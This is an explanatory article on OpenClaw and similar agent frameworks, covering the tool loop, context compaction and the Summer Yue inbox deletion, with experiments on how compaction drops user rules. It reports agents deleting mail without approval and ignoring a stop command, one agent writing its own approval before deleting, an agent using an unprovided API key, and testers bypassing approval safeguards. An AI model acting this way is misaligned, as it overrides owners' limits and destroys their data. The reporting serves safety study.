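# Security failures of early homebrew agent frameworks: accidental deletion, context compaction and over-privileged credentials

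## What a homebrew agent framework is and how it runs

A homebrew agent framework is open-source software that people install on their own computers so that a language model can read and sort their mail, run commands, edit files and sometimes move money for them. The framework turns part of the text the model produces into actions. The best-known example is OpenClaw, which the Austrian software engineer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025. Within a few months, agents of this kind had deleted mail that an owner wanted to keep and sent cryptocurrency tokens by mistake. Both accidents arose from ordinary features of the software, and no attacker was involved.

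### Tokens, context windows and tool calls

A language model takes in text and continues it one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of a word. Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can process at once, and the instructions, the conversation so far and any documents must all fit inside it. Windows have grown large, and Steinberger recalls in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for OpenClaw* that he once loaded his WhatsApp messages into GPT-4.1, whose window held a million tokens. Several years of email can still overflow a window of that size.

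The model keeps nothing from one request to the next. An assistant appears to remember last Tuesday's conversation because the surrounding software sends it along with today's question. *How to build and secure a personal AI agent with OpenClaw*, from freeCodeCamp, calls this step context assembly and describes it as "the most consequential engineering decision in any agentic system". The claim is strong but defensible, since the model has no access to whatever the software leaves out.

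On its own, a model can only produce text. A framework lets the model act by sending it a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the parameters it takes. The model can reply in prose or emit a tool call, a structured request that names one tool and fills in its parameters. The framework carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which may respond with another tool call. An agent is a program that repeats this cycle, with the model choosing each next step.

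### One request through the loop

Suppose an owner types into WhatsApp, "which of these emails could go?" The mail commands below are invented, but the order of events comes from the May 2026 version of *Agent loop*, a page in OpenClaw's documentation.

The framework first works out which session the message belongs to. A session is one continuous conversation with its own stored transcript. The framework runs one request per session at a time so that two runs cannot scramble the same history. It then assembles the text for the model. The system prompt comes first and contains general instructions, descriptions of the tools and the contents of some files the owner has written. The earlier conversation follows, and the question about the emails comes last. If the owner once wrote "ask before deleting", that rule exists only as a line somewhere in this text.

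The framework sends the whole package to the company that hosts the model. The model hasn't received any email yet, so it should respond with a tool call, such as a request to run a shell command that lists the hundred newest messages. (The shell lets a user control a computer by typing commands.) The framework checks that the parameters have the right form, runs the command on the owner's machine and captures the output, which gives the sender, subject and date of each message. It adds the call and the output to the transcript, which makes it a few thousand tokens longer, and sends everything to the model again.

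This time the model responds with a second tool call, to open six messages with uninformative subject lines. The framework runs it, appends the six texts and sends everything to the model a third time. The model now replies only with text, saying that thirty newsletters and some old delivery notices could be deleted. Because the reply contains no tool call, the loop ends, and the framework saves the transcript and delivers the answer to WhatsApp. *Agent loop*, a guide to Amazon's coding agent Kiro, describes the same pattern, in which a turn with two tool calls has three cycles of request and response.

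The second response could instead have been a command to delete the thirty newsletters. The phrase "could go" asks for an opinion, but a model can read it as an order, and the framework treats a deletion like any other well-formed tool call. The parameter check confirms that a message number is a number, but nothing in the basic loop checks whether the owner wanted the message deleted. OpenClaw lets an add-on inspect and block each tool call just before it runs, and it has an approval step for shell commands, but these protect only owners whose installations use them.

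The loop runs until the model stops requesting tools or time runs out. In May 2026 the default limit on a run was 48 hours. Each pass makes the transcript longer, so a big enough job fills the context window. The framework then replaces older history with a summary and continues. This is called compaction, and the summary can omit the instruction to ask first.

Within those limits, a model can combine tools in ways nobody planned. On a trip to Marrakesh, Steinberger sent his prototype a voice message, and it replied even though he had built it to handle only text and images. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, he says the agent explained that it had inspected the file, recognised a sound format, converted it with a program already on the machine, found an OpenAI key that nobody had pointed it to, and used that key to have the recording transcribed. An agent's account of its own steps is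 weak evidence for these details. Steinberger describes the reply as the moment the project won him over.

### From AutoGPT to OpenClaw

The loop is older than OpenClaw. In March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, Toran Bruce Richards published AutoGPT, a program that took a goal in plain language, asked the model for a next step, carried it out and fed the result back to the model. Yohei Nakajima's BabyAGI, a short script built around a to-do list, appeared at almost the same time. One model call performed the top task, another proposed new tasks based on the result, and a third reordered the list. Both programs drew huge attention, but neither became a dependable assistant, because the models of 2023 too easily lost track of the task or repeated the same steps.

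The loop first came into everyday use in programming. *What I learned building an opinionated and minimal coding agent* (Zechner, 2025) lists Claude Code, Codex, Amp, Droid and opencode as the programs that programmers had come to use daily that year. All five let a model read and edit a project's files and run commands. Mario Zechner found that Claude Code had grown too elaborate for his taste, so he wrote a smaller coding agent called pi.

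Steinberger had wanted a personal assistant since April 2025 and assumed the big AI companies would build one. By November none had, so he made his own. The first version, which took an hour to build, passed each incoming WhatsApp message to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and sent the output back to the chat.

Steinberger called it WhatsApp Relay and then Clawd, a pun on Anthropic's model Claude. According to the encyclopedia entry *OpenClaw*, it was first released as Clawdbot on 24 November 2025 and became Moltbot on 27 January 2026, after a request from Anthropic's lawyers. Three days later, Steinberger chose to rename it OpenClaw, according to Morph's *Clawdbot* (2026). Reports of the accidents of early 2026 may therefore use any of these last three names.

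The project suddenly became famous around the time it was renamed. According to *Agents Unleashed*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, a post on the technology forum Hacker News set off the surge in late January. Steinberger's own post introducing the name OpenClaw reports two million visitors in a week and more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, the site that hosts the code. *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 200,000 stars by late February, and *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 330,000 by May. Starring a project bookmarks it without installing it, so these numbers measure attention better than use.

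Steinberger presented the project as unfinished. In the same post, he described it as a weekend project that had "grown far beyond what I could maintain alone", listed 34 recent changes to tighten security, and warned that prompt injection (hidden instructions in material that an agent reads) remained unsolved across the industry. He was franker in the interview, saying that around the turn of the year he had put his own agent into a public chat server before building any sandbox (an enclosure that limits what an agent's commands can reach). Its protection was a sentence in the prompt telling it to listen only to him. Strangers tried to break it, and he kept working in the open. Willison (2026) noted that in mid-February Steinberger announced he was joining OpenAI and would hand the project to an independent foundation.

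### The parts of OpenClaw

OpenClaw changes quickly. By the interviewer's count, Steinberger made 6,600 changes to the code in January 2026 alone. What follows is a rough account of how it was set up in the first half of that year, when its early accidents happened.

The gateway is the central component, a single process that runs continuously in the background. OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* describes it as managing all the messaging channels: WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Discord, Signal, iMessage and a web chat. By default, it accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. An owner can pair phones and other machines with it as "nodes", which let the agent use a camera, record a screen or look up a location.

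The loop came from Zechner's coding agent, pi. Steinberger built pi directly into the gateway, as OpenClaw's *Pi Integration Architecture* describes. Pi has four tools, for reading, writing and editing files and running shell commands. OpenClaw replaced these with its own versions and added tools for web browsing, messaging and scheduling. Ronacher (2026), in *Pi*, describes OpenClaw as an agent on a chat channel that "just runs code", which the shell tool lets it do. A shell command can do nearly anything the logged-in user could do by typing, including deleting files and starting any program that already has its own login. The browser tool gives the agent similar abilities on websites, because it controls a copy of Chrome that the agent manages. By November 2026 the project had absorbed the loop into its own code and no longer called it pi, but the cycle of model call and tool call had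 not changed.

Since the model remembers nothing, OpenClaw keeps its lasting instructions in text files, in a folder called the workspace. OpenClaw's *Agent runtime* lists them: `AGENTS.md` for operating instructions, `SOUL.md` for persona and boundaries, `USER.md` for facts about the owner, `MEMORY.md` for long-term notes and a few more. At the start of each session, the framework copies their contents into the system prompt, truncating long files. A careful owner would use these files to write down what the agent must not do, but they are only text. According to the same documentation, the tools section of `AGENTS.md` offers guidance on using tools but does not control which tools exist. An owner who writes "never use the shell" there is only asking the model not to use it, and must change a separate setting, the tool policy, to remove the shell.

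The last part is the timer, which in OpenClaw started a turn of the loop without a message from anyone, so that the model could look for things that needed attention. It ran every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some kinds of Anthropic login. The project called this a heartbeat. It ran in the owner's main session, so the agent could call tools at night with nobody reading, and each heartbeat could add text to the same transcript as the owner's conversations. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* records that ordinary scheduled jobs later replaced heartbeats, and that one of these jobs still checks in every half hour on a fresh installation.

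### What makes it homebrew

Steinberger's slogan was "Your assistant. Your machine. Your rules." The owner picks a model, pays for access to it, connects the accounts and keeps the machine running, often a Mac mini left on day and night, as Scientific American's *OpenClaw* reported. The agent then acts under the owner's user account and logins, so its deletions look the same on the mail server as the owner's.

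Safety is also left to the owner, though OpenClaw does provide some protections. Its documentation from March 2026 describes a sandbox mode, filters on which tools an agent may use, and a container for shell commands. In the talk that AI Engineer's *State of the Claw* summarises, Steinberger said that one much-publicised vulnerability depended on a setup that contradicted the project's default advice. Two descriptions are therefore too strong if taken literally. Ben Seri of the security firm Zafran told Fortune (2026) that "the only rule is that it has no rules", and Ying and colleagues write that agents run directly on the host machine, without rigorous isolation and with the user's access to the disk.

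That defence is fair, but it depends on owners reading and following the advice. In *Who is OpenClaw for?*, a sceptical blog post, uzyn says most of the enthusiasm comes from people with enough skill to install the system but not enough to manage it. Nobody seems to have measured this, though it fits with the product's growth from a hobbyist's weekend project to two million visitors in about two months. For such owners, a sentence in a chat or a workspace file may be the only safeguard.

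### Why commercial coding agents belong in the comparison

Some of the best-documented accidents happened to users of commercial coding agents rather than OpenClaw, but they are relevant because the systems work in nearly the same way. OpenClaw began as a relay to one commercial coding agent and then ran on another coding agent, pi. In both OpenClaw and commercial coding agents, a model reads a transcript that has to fit in a context window and issues shell commands, which a framework runs with whatever permissions it has. If a rule drops out of the context, a coding agent can wipe a database and an OpenClaw agent can wipe a mailbox.

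In 2025, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues at IBM Research attacked two proprietary agent products and found weaknesses similar to those of open-source frameworks (*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, 2026). One product, an assistant for repairing code, relied on the user's approval and on lists of permitted commands, and the testers bypassed both. Two products are a small sample, and a safeguard that fails against an attacker might still stop an honest mistake, but the result is evidence against the assumption that a commercial agent's safeguards are of a different kind.

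Coding agents and OpenClaw are used in different settings, which affects how much damage a mistake does. A programmer usually sits at the terminal while a coding agent works, and usually keeps the project under version control, which stores earlier versions of every file. An OpenClaw owner may be out with a phone while the agent works through a mailbox or a wallet that can't be restored to an earlier state. Coding agents are therefore better evidence of how a destructive command comes about than of how much a private owner could lose.

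## How compaction removed an instruction and an inbox was deleted

An agent working through a large mailbox can fill its context window and trigger compaction before it finishes. If the compacted summary omits the owner's request to "ask before deleting", the agent keeps working without that rule. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, believes this is how OpenClaw came to delete mail from her inbox in February 2026.

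### What sets compaction off, and what it replaces

Compaction needs a trigger and a compactor, which is the model and prompt that write the summary. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, express the trigger as an inequality:

ℓ(H) ≥ α · L

Here H is the conversation so far, ℓ(H) is its length in tokens, L is the size of the context window, and α is the fraction of the window that triggers compaction. Once the inequality holds, the compactor reads H and writes a much shorter text, which the framework sends to the model in place of H from then on.

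Frameworks set α differently. Inspect, a model-testing framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compacts at 0.9 of the window by default, according to UK AISI's *Compaction*. In February 2026, OpenClaw used a fixed reserve instead of a fraction. It compacted after a completed turn if the tokens in context exceeded the window minus the reserve, according to OpenClaw's *Session Management & Compaction (Deep Dive)* (2026). The reserve left room for the next prompt and reply, and was at least 20,000 tokens by default. With a 20,000-token reserve, OpenClaw compacted above 108,000 tokens in a 128,000-token window (α ≈ 0.84) and above 980,000 tokens in a million-token window (α = 0.98). If a session outgrew the window before a turn had finished, the model's provider rejected the request as too long, and OpenClaw compacted the history and tried again.

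To compact a conversation, the framework keeps roughly the last 20,000 tokens untouched and gives everything earlier to the compactor. It stores the resulting summary in the transcript, along with a pointer to the first message it kept. The next request to the model contains the system prompt, the summary and the kept messages. The old messages stay on disk, because OpenClaw only added to transcript files, but the model no longer receives them.

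Wang and colleagues observe that compactors favour task continuity, meaning the objective, the state of the work and the next steps. In their tests, histories of 100,000 tokens became summaries of about 350 to 860 tokens. A standing instruction is easy to lose in a summary that short because it isn't part of the goal. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for an email telling Sarah that the user will be late, but wants to see the draft before anything is sent. If the summary drops the second half, the request still describes a sensible job, so nobody reading the summary would notice the omission.

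### The memory flush

Before Yue's accident, OpenClaw already had a safeguard against such losses, called the memory flush. When a session came within 4,000 tokens of the compaction trigger, the framework inserted a turn, hidden from the owner, prompting the model to save anything important to a file. OpenClaw Playbook, a commercial guide, reproduces a version of the documentation's prompt that begins "Write any lasting notes to memory/YYYY-MM-DD.md". If the model had nothing to save, it replied with a code word that the framework kept out of the chat. The flush was on by default and ran once per compaction, but it did not run if the agent lacked permission to write to its workspace.

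The flush works better for facts and decisions than for a rule like "don't delete until I tell you to". The model has to judge what is worth keeping long term, and it may not save a condition that applies to only one task. Even if it saves the rule to disk, the rule helps only if the model reads it again after compaction.

The flush also may not run before compaction. If each email takes 500 tokens, eight emails fill the 4,000-token gap between the two marks. A tool call that returns 25 emails adds 12,500 tokens and can carry the session past both marks in one step.

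### A rule in a file and a rule in the chat

Compaction shortens the conversation but doesn't change the system prompt, including the workspace files copied into it. After a compaction, the model therefore still sees a line in `AGENTS.md` that forbids deleting mail without approval. A rule typed into WhatsApp is part of the conversation, so it stays word for word only while it is among the last 20,000 tokens. After that, the model sees it only if the compactor repeated it in the summary, or if the agent or the owner copied it into a file that the model reads again.

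By early March 2026, OpenClaw reinserted the "Session Startup" and "Red Lines" sections of `AGENTS.md` after each compaction, up to 3,000 characters. The notice inserted with them, shown in the OpenClaw code change *feat(compaction): make post-compaction context sections configurable*, described the summary as "a hint, NOT a substitute for your startup sequence".

A rule is safer in a workspace file, but it can still be lost. According to codepointer's *8 Ways to Stop Agents from Losing Context*, OpenClaw trims an overlong file by cutting from the middle and keeping more of the beginning than the end. A rule in the middle may therefore never reach the model.

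### Why a small inbox never reaches the trigger

Suppose a model has a 128,000-token window, the framework compacts the context at 80% of it, the system prompt and tool descriptions take up 10,000 tokens, and each email takes 500. The threshold is then 0.8 × 128,000 = 102,400 tokens, which leaves 92,400 for email. The agent can read 184 emails before the 185th triggers compaction.

After the compaction, the context holds the same 10,000 fixed tokens, a summary of perhaps 1,000 tokens and the 20,000 most recent tokens, for a total of about 31,000. About 143 more emails can fit before the next compaction.

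| Emails the agent reads | Tokens without compaction | Compactions |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30,000 | 0 |
| 184 | 102,000 | 0 |
| 500 | 260,000 | 3 |
| 2,000 | 1,010,000 | 13 |

The 500-token figure is somewhat high for short messages. Messages in the test mailbox that Wang and colleagues built, described below, average about 340 tokens. A command that lists only senders, subjects and dates uses far fewer, so compaction starts later.

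Testing the agent on 40 emails uses less than a third of the context available before compaction starts. Repeating the test every day for a month barely changes this, because OpenClaw by default started a new session after four o'clock each morning. A month of successful tests therefore shows that the agent follows a rule when the original wording is in its context, but not whether it still does so after compaction has summarized the rule.

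With 2,000 emails, the rule has to survive 13 summaries, each written partly from the one before. If each compactor run had an independent 0.9 probability of keeping the rule, its chance of surviving all 13 would be 0.9¹³, or about 25%. Independence is a crude assumption, since a rule stated prominently in one summary is probably more likely to survive the next. But a rule that is dropped once doesn't come back by itself. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* describes a rule given only in the main chat as "borderline guaranteed to be forgotten sooner or later", which only mildly exaggerates the risk for a job of this length.

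### Summer Yue's inbox

Yue described the accident on X on 23 February 2026, and Willison (2026) reproduces the main posts. She had been using OpenClaw, running on a Mac mini, to suggest which emails to archive or delete. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes a reply in which she said this had worked for weeks on what she called her "toy inbox".

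Then she gave the agent her real inbox. Tom's Hardware reports that the agent was archiving old mail from other accounts when she asked it to "check this inbox too and suggest what you would archive or delete", and that she ended the message with "don't action until I tell you to".

Yue posted a screenshot of the chat, which Willison describes as showing the agent running shell commands to search her Gmail account and trash messages. A comment in one command reads "trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15", with an exception for messages already on a keep list. Another reads "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue told the agent to stop, but it kept going, and she had to run to the Mac mini to stop it.

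Those comments show that the agent was working with a cutoff date and a keep list, so it had not lost track of the job. It was missing, or ignoring, only the condition Yue had put on the job. A compactor that favours task continuity would produce this pattern.

Yue said her real inbox "was too huge and triggered compaction", and that during compaction "it lost my original instruction". She called the accident a rookie mistake and blamed it on her overconfidence after weeks of success.

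Accounts differ on how much mail she lost, and the posts that Willison reproduces give no number. TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) reports more than 200 emails. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, gives the figure as "hundreds", and IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* gives it as "thousands". Ahmed's *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (2026) reports that Kate Crawford, a professor at the University of Southern California, told an industry congress that the agent had deleted the entire inbox. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete.

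The best-supported estimate of how many emails the agent deleted is "hundreds." The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that the agent gave this figure in its reply to Yue afterwards. The figure includes archived messages as well as deleted ones.

### Other explanations for the deletions

Before the accident, Yue had removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's workspace files. "Maybe I missed something", she wrote in a reply that Windows Central quotes. If she did, any remaining instruction would have come back with the system prompt after every compaction, while her request to wait would have survived only if the summary included it.

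The agent's work in her other accounts may also have contributed. It was already archiving old mail there, apparently with her permission. A summary of the whole session could easily have merged the two jobs into a single task of clearing old mail from all her accounts. That would still be a failure of compaction, but a different one from dropping a sentence.

The model may instead have broken the rule while it was still in context. When Yue later asked about the rule, the agent replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it", according to The Daily Star. This is weak evidence because Yue had just reminded the agent of the rule, and a model can produce a fitting apology whether or not the rule was in its context an hour earlier.

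OpenClaw's transcript file should hold both her original message and any summary that replaced it, so comparing the two would probably show whether compaction removed her instruction. But the file has not been published. CoClaw's *Summer Yue and the Inbox Deletion That Made Approval Feel Fragile* notes that the public record contains no session log, full prompt transcript or developer post-mortem.

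### An experiment on the diagnosis

Wang and colleagues based an experiment on the reported accident. Their agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and had a mailbox of 460 emails. Most came from the Enron corpus, a public collection of the bankrupt energy company's mail. The mailbox contained about 157,000 tokens, and the framework compacted its context at 100,000, so reading the whole inbox would trigger compaction. The compactor used the summary prompt from pi, the coding agent inside OpenClaw.

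The opening message asked the agent to go through the whole inbox and suggest what to delete, and it included the words "don't act until I tell you to". The agent had a working delete tool with no approval prompt. After that message, a script played the user, sending replies such as "Continue." but never approving a deletion.

The researchers ran 20 sessions up to compaction and let the compactor summarise each one. They then continued each session five times, with a different phrase each time, which gave 100 continuations. They repeated all 100 from the same summaries, but restated the rule in the first message after the compaction.

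| Stage or condition | Sessions with an unauthorised deletion |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, rule restated | 13 of 100 |

In 28 of the 30 sessions with deletions, the summary had omitted the rule. One summary changed the task to deleting promotional and spam emails, and the agent then deleted ten messages.

In the published figures, the summary contained the rule in 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted mail in 2 of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the 75 where the summary lacked the rule (37%). Losing the rule made a deletion much more likely, but the agent still deleted nothing in most sessions without it, perhaps because many of those summaries still described the job as making suggestions.

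The zero in the table is weaker evidence than it looks. An agent that has read most of a mailbox may be more ready to act on it than one that has just started, regardless of compaction. Ruling this out would have required sessions that continued past 100,000 tokens with their history intact. The sample is also effectively smaller than 100 sessions, because they share 20 histories and 20 summaries.

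The version with the restated rule is a better test because it started from the same summaries and mailboxes and differed only in the added rule. Restating the rule cut the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13, which is good evidence that the missing rule caused many of them.

It also shows that an agent can break a rule that is visible to it. In one of the 13 failures, the agent itself wrote a statement resembling an approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time, eventually deleting eight messages.

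The experiment shows that Yue's explanation could be right. A similar instruction, an oversized inbox and OpenClaw's inherited summary prompt were enough to produce similar behaviour, and the paper's wider tests found that compactors often drop such rules. But the experiment can't show what happened on her Mac mini. Her agent may have used a model more or less careful than gpt-oss-120b. It was also handling other accounts and may still have had an instruction to be proactive, and either could have made it more likely to act than the agent in the experiment. The 30% rate is therefore not an estimate of the chance that the same thing would happen to her inbox.

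Compaction is still the best available explanation for the deletion. Yue reported that a compaction had occurred, and OpenClaw's status command would have let her check. In the experiment, when a deletion followed a compaction, the summary had nearly always left out the rule.

### How OpenClaw changed compaction during 2026

The developers were working on compaction before the accident. OpenClaw's (2026) release notes of 23 January list a better way to split long histories for the compactor and retries for failed summaries. In mid-February, the main documentation page on the subject, OpenClaw's *Context Window & Compaction* (2026), described the summary, the recent messages that stay intact and the memory flush, but it described no separate protection for instructions typed in chat.

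In March, version 2026.3.7 let owners choose which sections of `AGENTS.md` returned after a compaction. It also let add-ons react just before and after a compaction. solomonneas.dev's *OpenClaw v2026.3.7* recommends using this to find out why a session seems to have forgotten things. A second release a week later made summaries preserve the agent's personality and the language of the conversation, according to realvco's *v2026.3.13* (2026).

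By July, according to OpenClaw's *Session management deep dive*, the project no longer restored sections of `AGENTS.md` after a compaction by default, and owners had to turn this on. The file still reached the model through the system prompt, so owners lost only a second, more recent copy of their rules. OpenClaw now also checked the quality of summaries by default in its more careful "safeguard" mode. In March, owners had to turn that check on.

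OpenClaw's November documentation, *Compaction*, describes much larger changes. Compaction normally starts at 75% of the context window or at the old reserve-based threshold, whichever comes first. For a 128,000-token window, that is 96,000 tokens instead of 108,000. The compactor receives at most about 40,000 tokens of a long history, and a quarter of that goes to the owner's older messages so that bulky tool results can't displace them.

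OpenClaw now also adds direct quotations from recent user messages after the compactor's summary, and it selects them without using a model. It keeps a copy of the request the agent is working on, up to a size limit, through repeated compactions.

That copy would probably have helped Yue, because her rule was in the same message as her request. A rule from a separate message weeks earlier has less protection, because it survives only if it is recent enough for the framework to quote or if the compactor includes it.

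According to the November documentation, compaction can still lose information. When a summary repeatedly fails its quality check, OpenClaw stores the best one it has, a fallback described as "deliberately lossy", and warns the owner that older details and pending requests may be missing. The memory flush remains optional, and compaction can proceed even if the flush fails. If an automatic summary times out and no earlier one can replace it, OpenClaw keeps the recent messages and the pending request but removes older messages from the model's context without summarising them. It logs this but posts no notice in the chat.

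## How often compaction drops rules, and what preserves them

The inbox experiment tested one instruction on one model. Other experiments from 2026 covered hundreds of rules and more than a dozen models, and found that some compactors keep nearly every rule while others keep none. Rules are much more likely to survive when the framework stores them outside the summary, although an agent can still break a rule that is in its context.

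### The rise in violations that compaction causes

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested seven models on nine tasks. Each task opens with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. The agent then does unrelated work, which lengthens its history, and finally receives a request that would break the rule, such as sending a contract to an outside lawyer. The request contains everything the agent needs, so missing information can't explain a refusal. A short program checks the agent's tool call for the forbidden effect, for instance an address outside the company's domain.

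Chen measured the rise in violations that compaction alone causes:

Δ = v(M, [C(H); r]) − v(M, [H; r])

Here M is the model, H is the history containing the rule, C(H) is that history after compaction, and r is the forbidden request. The function v gives the probability that the model breaks the rule. The model and the request are the same in both terms, so only compaction can account for the difference.

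The main experiment tested seven models on nine tasks under seven conditions, with three repetitions of each, for a total of 1,323 episodes. The central comparison uses 378 of them, half with the full history and half with a compacted one. The models never broke a rule with the full history, but they broke rules in 30% of episodes after compaction. When Chen left the rule out, the models took the forbidden action 47% of the time, so compaction undid nearly two-thirds of the rule's effect.

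The models differed greatly in how often they broke the rule after compaction. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 broke it in 59% of episodes, GPT-5.4-mini in 41%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 19% and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 4%. GLM-5.1 never broke it. Each figure is based on only 27 episodes. In a larger run with five of the models, the rate of rule-breaking rose by 37 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 31 to 43.

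Chen then had a language model judge whether each summary still contained the rule. The agent never broke the rule in the 90 episodes where it survived, but broke it in 38% of the 315 where the summary had dropped it. Those counts include histories with text planted to crowd out the rule or get it deleted, because an outsider whose text reaches the agent can also cause this loss.

A summary that loses a rule might be worse in other ways too, so the split doesn't prove that the missing rule caused the violations. Chen tested this on GLM-5.1 by editing its summaries. The agent broke the rule 60% of the time when it was removed by hand, and never when it was put back. It also never broke the rule with an uncompacted history of 5,900 tokens. This is good evidence that deleting the rule causes the violations, but 5,900 tokens is a short history. With a 128,000-token window, OpenClaw's February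 settings would have let a session grow about eighteen times as long before compacting it. Chen also gave the compactor a tight word limit, so the 30% figure applies to severe compaction.

### Whether the compactor or the agent is at fault

The same model normally writes the summary and then continues from it. Chen separated the two jobs by having each of three models continue from its own summaries and from those written by the other two. This table shows the percentage of episodes with a violation on the five tasks with organisation-specific rules.

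| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM rarely broke rules when working from its own summaries, but it broke them in 53% of episodes when working from DeepSeek's. Its good record in the main experiment therefore came from the way it writes summaries. Chen concludes that violations depend on the compactor and not the agent. Ruling out the agent goes too far, because when both models worked from DeepSeek's summaries, DeepSeek broke the rule nearly three times as often as Claude. With 15 episodes per cell, small differences in the table mean little, but this one is large.

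Shorter summaries lost more rules. As Chen cut the summary limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Repeated compaction also increased violations, which reached 78% after four rounds. An agent reading 2,000 emails could go through a dozen or more rounds.

Some frameworks save space by deleting the oldest messages. This led to rule violations in 38% of episodes, compared with 26% for summaries in the same comparison. A method that kept the oldest and newest messages and cut the middle led to none, because the rule was in the first message. It would not protect a rule that the owner adds halfway through.

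### Why some rules matter more when they disappear

Five of Chen's nine rules are an organisation's own policies, which forbid otherwise normal and helpful actions such as buying an item for more than $100 or writing an email in a language other than English. The other four are safety norms that models often follow anyway, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Compaction raised violations by 50 points for the organisation's policies and by 6 points for the safety norms.

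The gap arises because training has already taught the model to refuse certain requests. The model will still refuse to disclose a social security number after the rule against it disappears, but nothing else in the model discourages a $150 purchase once a $100 spending limit is gone. "Ask before deleting my mail" is like the spending limit, since clearing out old newsletters is a reasonable thing for an assistant to do. An owner who checks an agent's safety after compaction by asking for something outrageous can therefore be misled, because the agent may refuse even if it has lost every rule specific to that owner.

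The effect of compaction also depends on where the rule appears. Chen gave three models the same rules through different channels and compacted the history. Violations rose by 50 points when the rule was a user's instruction in the conversation, by 45 when it was an entry in the agent's memory, and by 33 when it came from a tool result. They did not rise when the rule was in the system message, because compaction doesn't change that message or the OpenClaw workspace files copied into it.

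Chen found similar losses in third-party software. With DeepSeek as the model, the agent broke the rule in 65% of 20 runs on a LangGraph setup with a summarising step, 95% with LangMem's summariser, and 100% with an AutoGen component that drops old messages. Chen did not test OpenClaw.

### What affects a rule's chance of surviving

Wang and colleagues measured the loss in much longer histories, of 100,000 tokens or more. The histories came from agents using tools, agents doing research on the web, and people chatting with ChatGPT. The researchers wrote 15 standing instructions, inserted each into the first user message of 50 histories of each kind, and checked whether the summary still contained it. On average, the compactors kept 17% of the instructions.

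That average covers eight compactors with very different results. Two of them don't use a prompt to write a summary at all. One keeps only the last five turns and the other strips out individual tokens, and both lost practically every rule. The results for two models, each with two summary prompts, show how wide the range is among the rest:

| Compactor | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
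| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, pi's prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, pi's prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

GPT-5.4-mini did better even though its histories were more than twice as long. Pi's prompt, which OpenClaw used, includes a "Constraints & Preferences" section for the compactor to fill in. This section usually helped with tool use and research but failed in the chat histories. The researchers had combined about 128 separate conversations to make each chat history, so the rule was one request among hundreds. Most real sessions are probably more coherent.

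The researchers also tested 126 instructions that programmers had written in GitHub issues, because inserting rules into other people's conversations is artificial. They looked for these instructions in summaries of the coding sessions that followed, and no compactor kept more than 28.6% of them.

The length of the tool-use history strongly affected how many rules survived compaction. The better compactors kept about 90% of the rules in histories of 10,000 tokens, but retention fell steadily as the histories grew, while the summaries barely got longer.

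Rules stated later survived more often. On the tool-use histories, gpt-oss-120b with pi's prompt kept 36% of rules from the first user message, 57% from the middle and 80% from the last. Halving the history to 50,000 tokens raised the figure for the first message to 59% but left the last almost unchanged, at 81%. Wang and colleagues infer that survival depends on the distance between the rule and the instruction to summarise, which comes right after the history. A rule that an owner gives only once, at the start of a big job, is therefore the most likely to be dropped.

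Owners can make a rule somewhat more likely to survive by changing its wording. With the same compactor, a plainly worded rule survived 24% of the time. Adding "This is an important constraint:" raised that to 38%, and adding "For the rest of this session" raised it to 36%. Using both gave 37%, about the same as either phrase alone. In a separate test on the chat histories, repeating the rule also helped. Most of the gain came within the first ten repetitions, and almost none came after thirty.

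### Losses in stronger models

Most of those compactors were small open-weight models. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested leading commercial models from earlier in the year on hours-long jobs. They used the coding agent OpenCode, varied its compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens, and recorded the scores and which rules survived.

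Scores hardly changed for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the two informative models with windows of about a million tokens. GPT-5.4 compacted about 15 times per run at the lowest setting and twice at the highest, and did about equally well. GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a 400,000-token window, did worse at the lowest setting on one benchmark, where agents reproduce the results of research papers, scoring 0.38 compared with about 0.60 from 260,000 tokens upwards. These comparisons use only a few tasks per benchmark with two runs each, so they could miss small effects.

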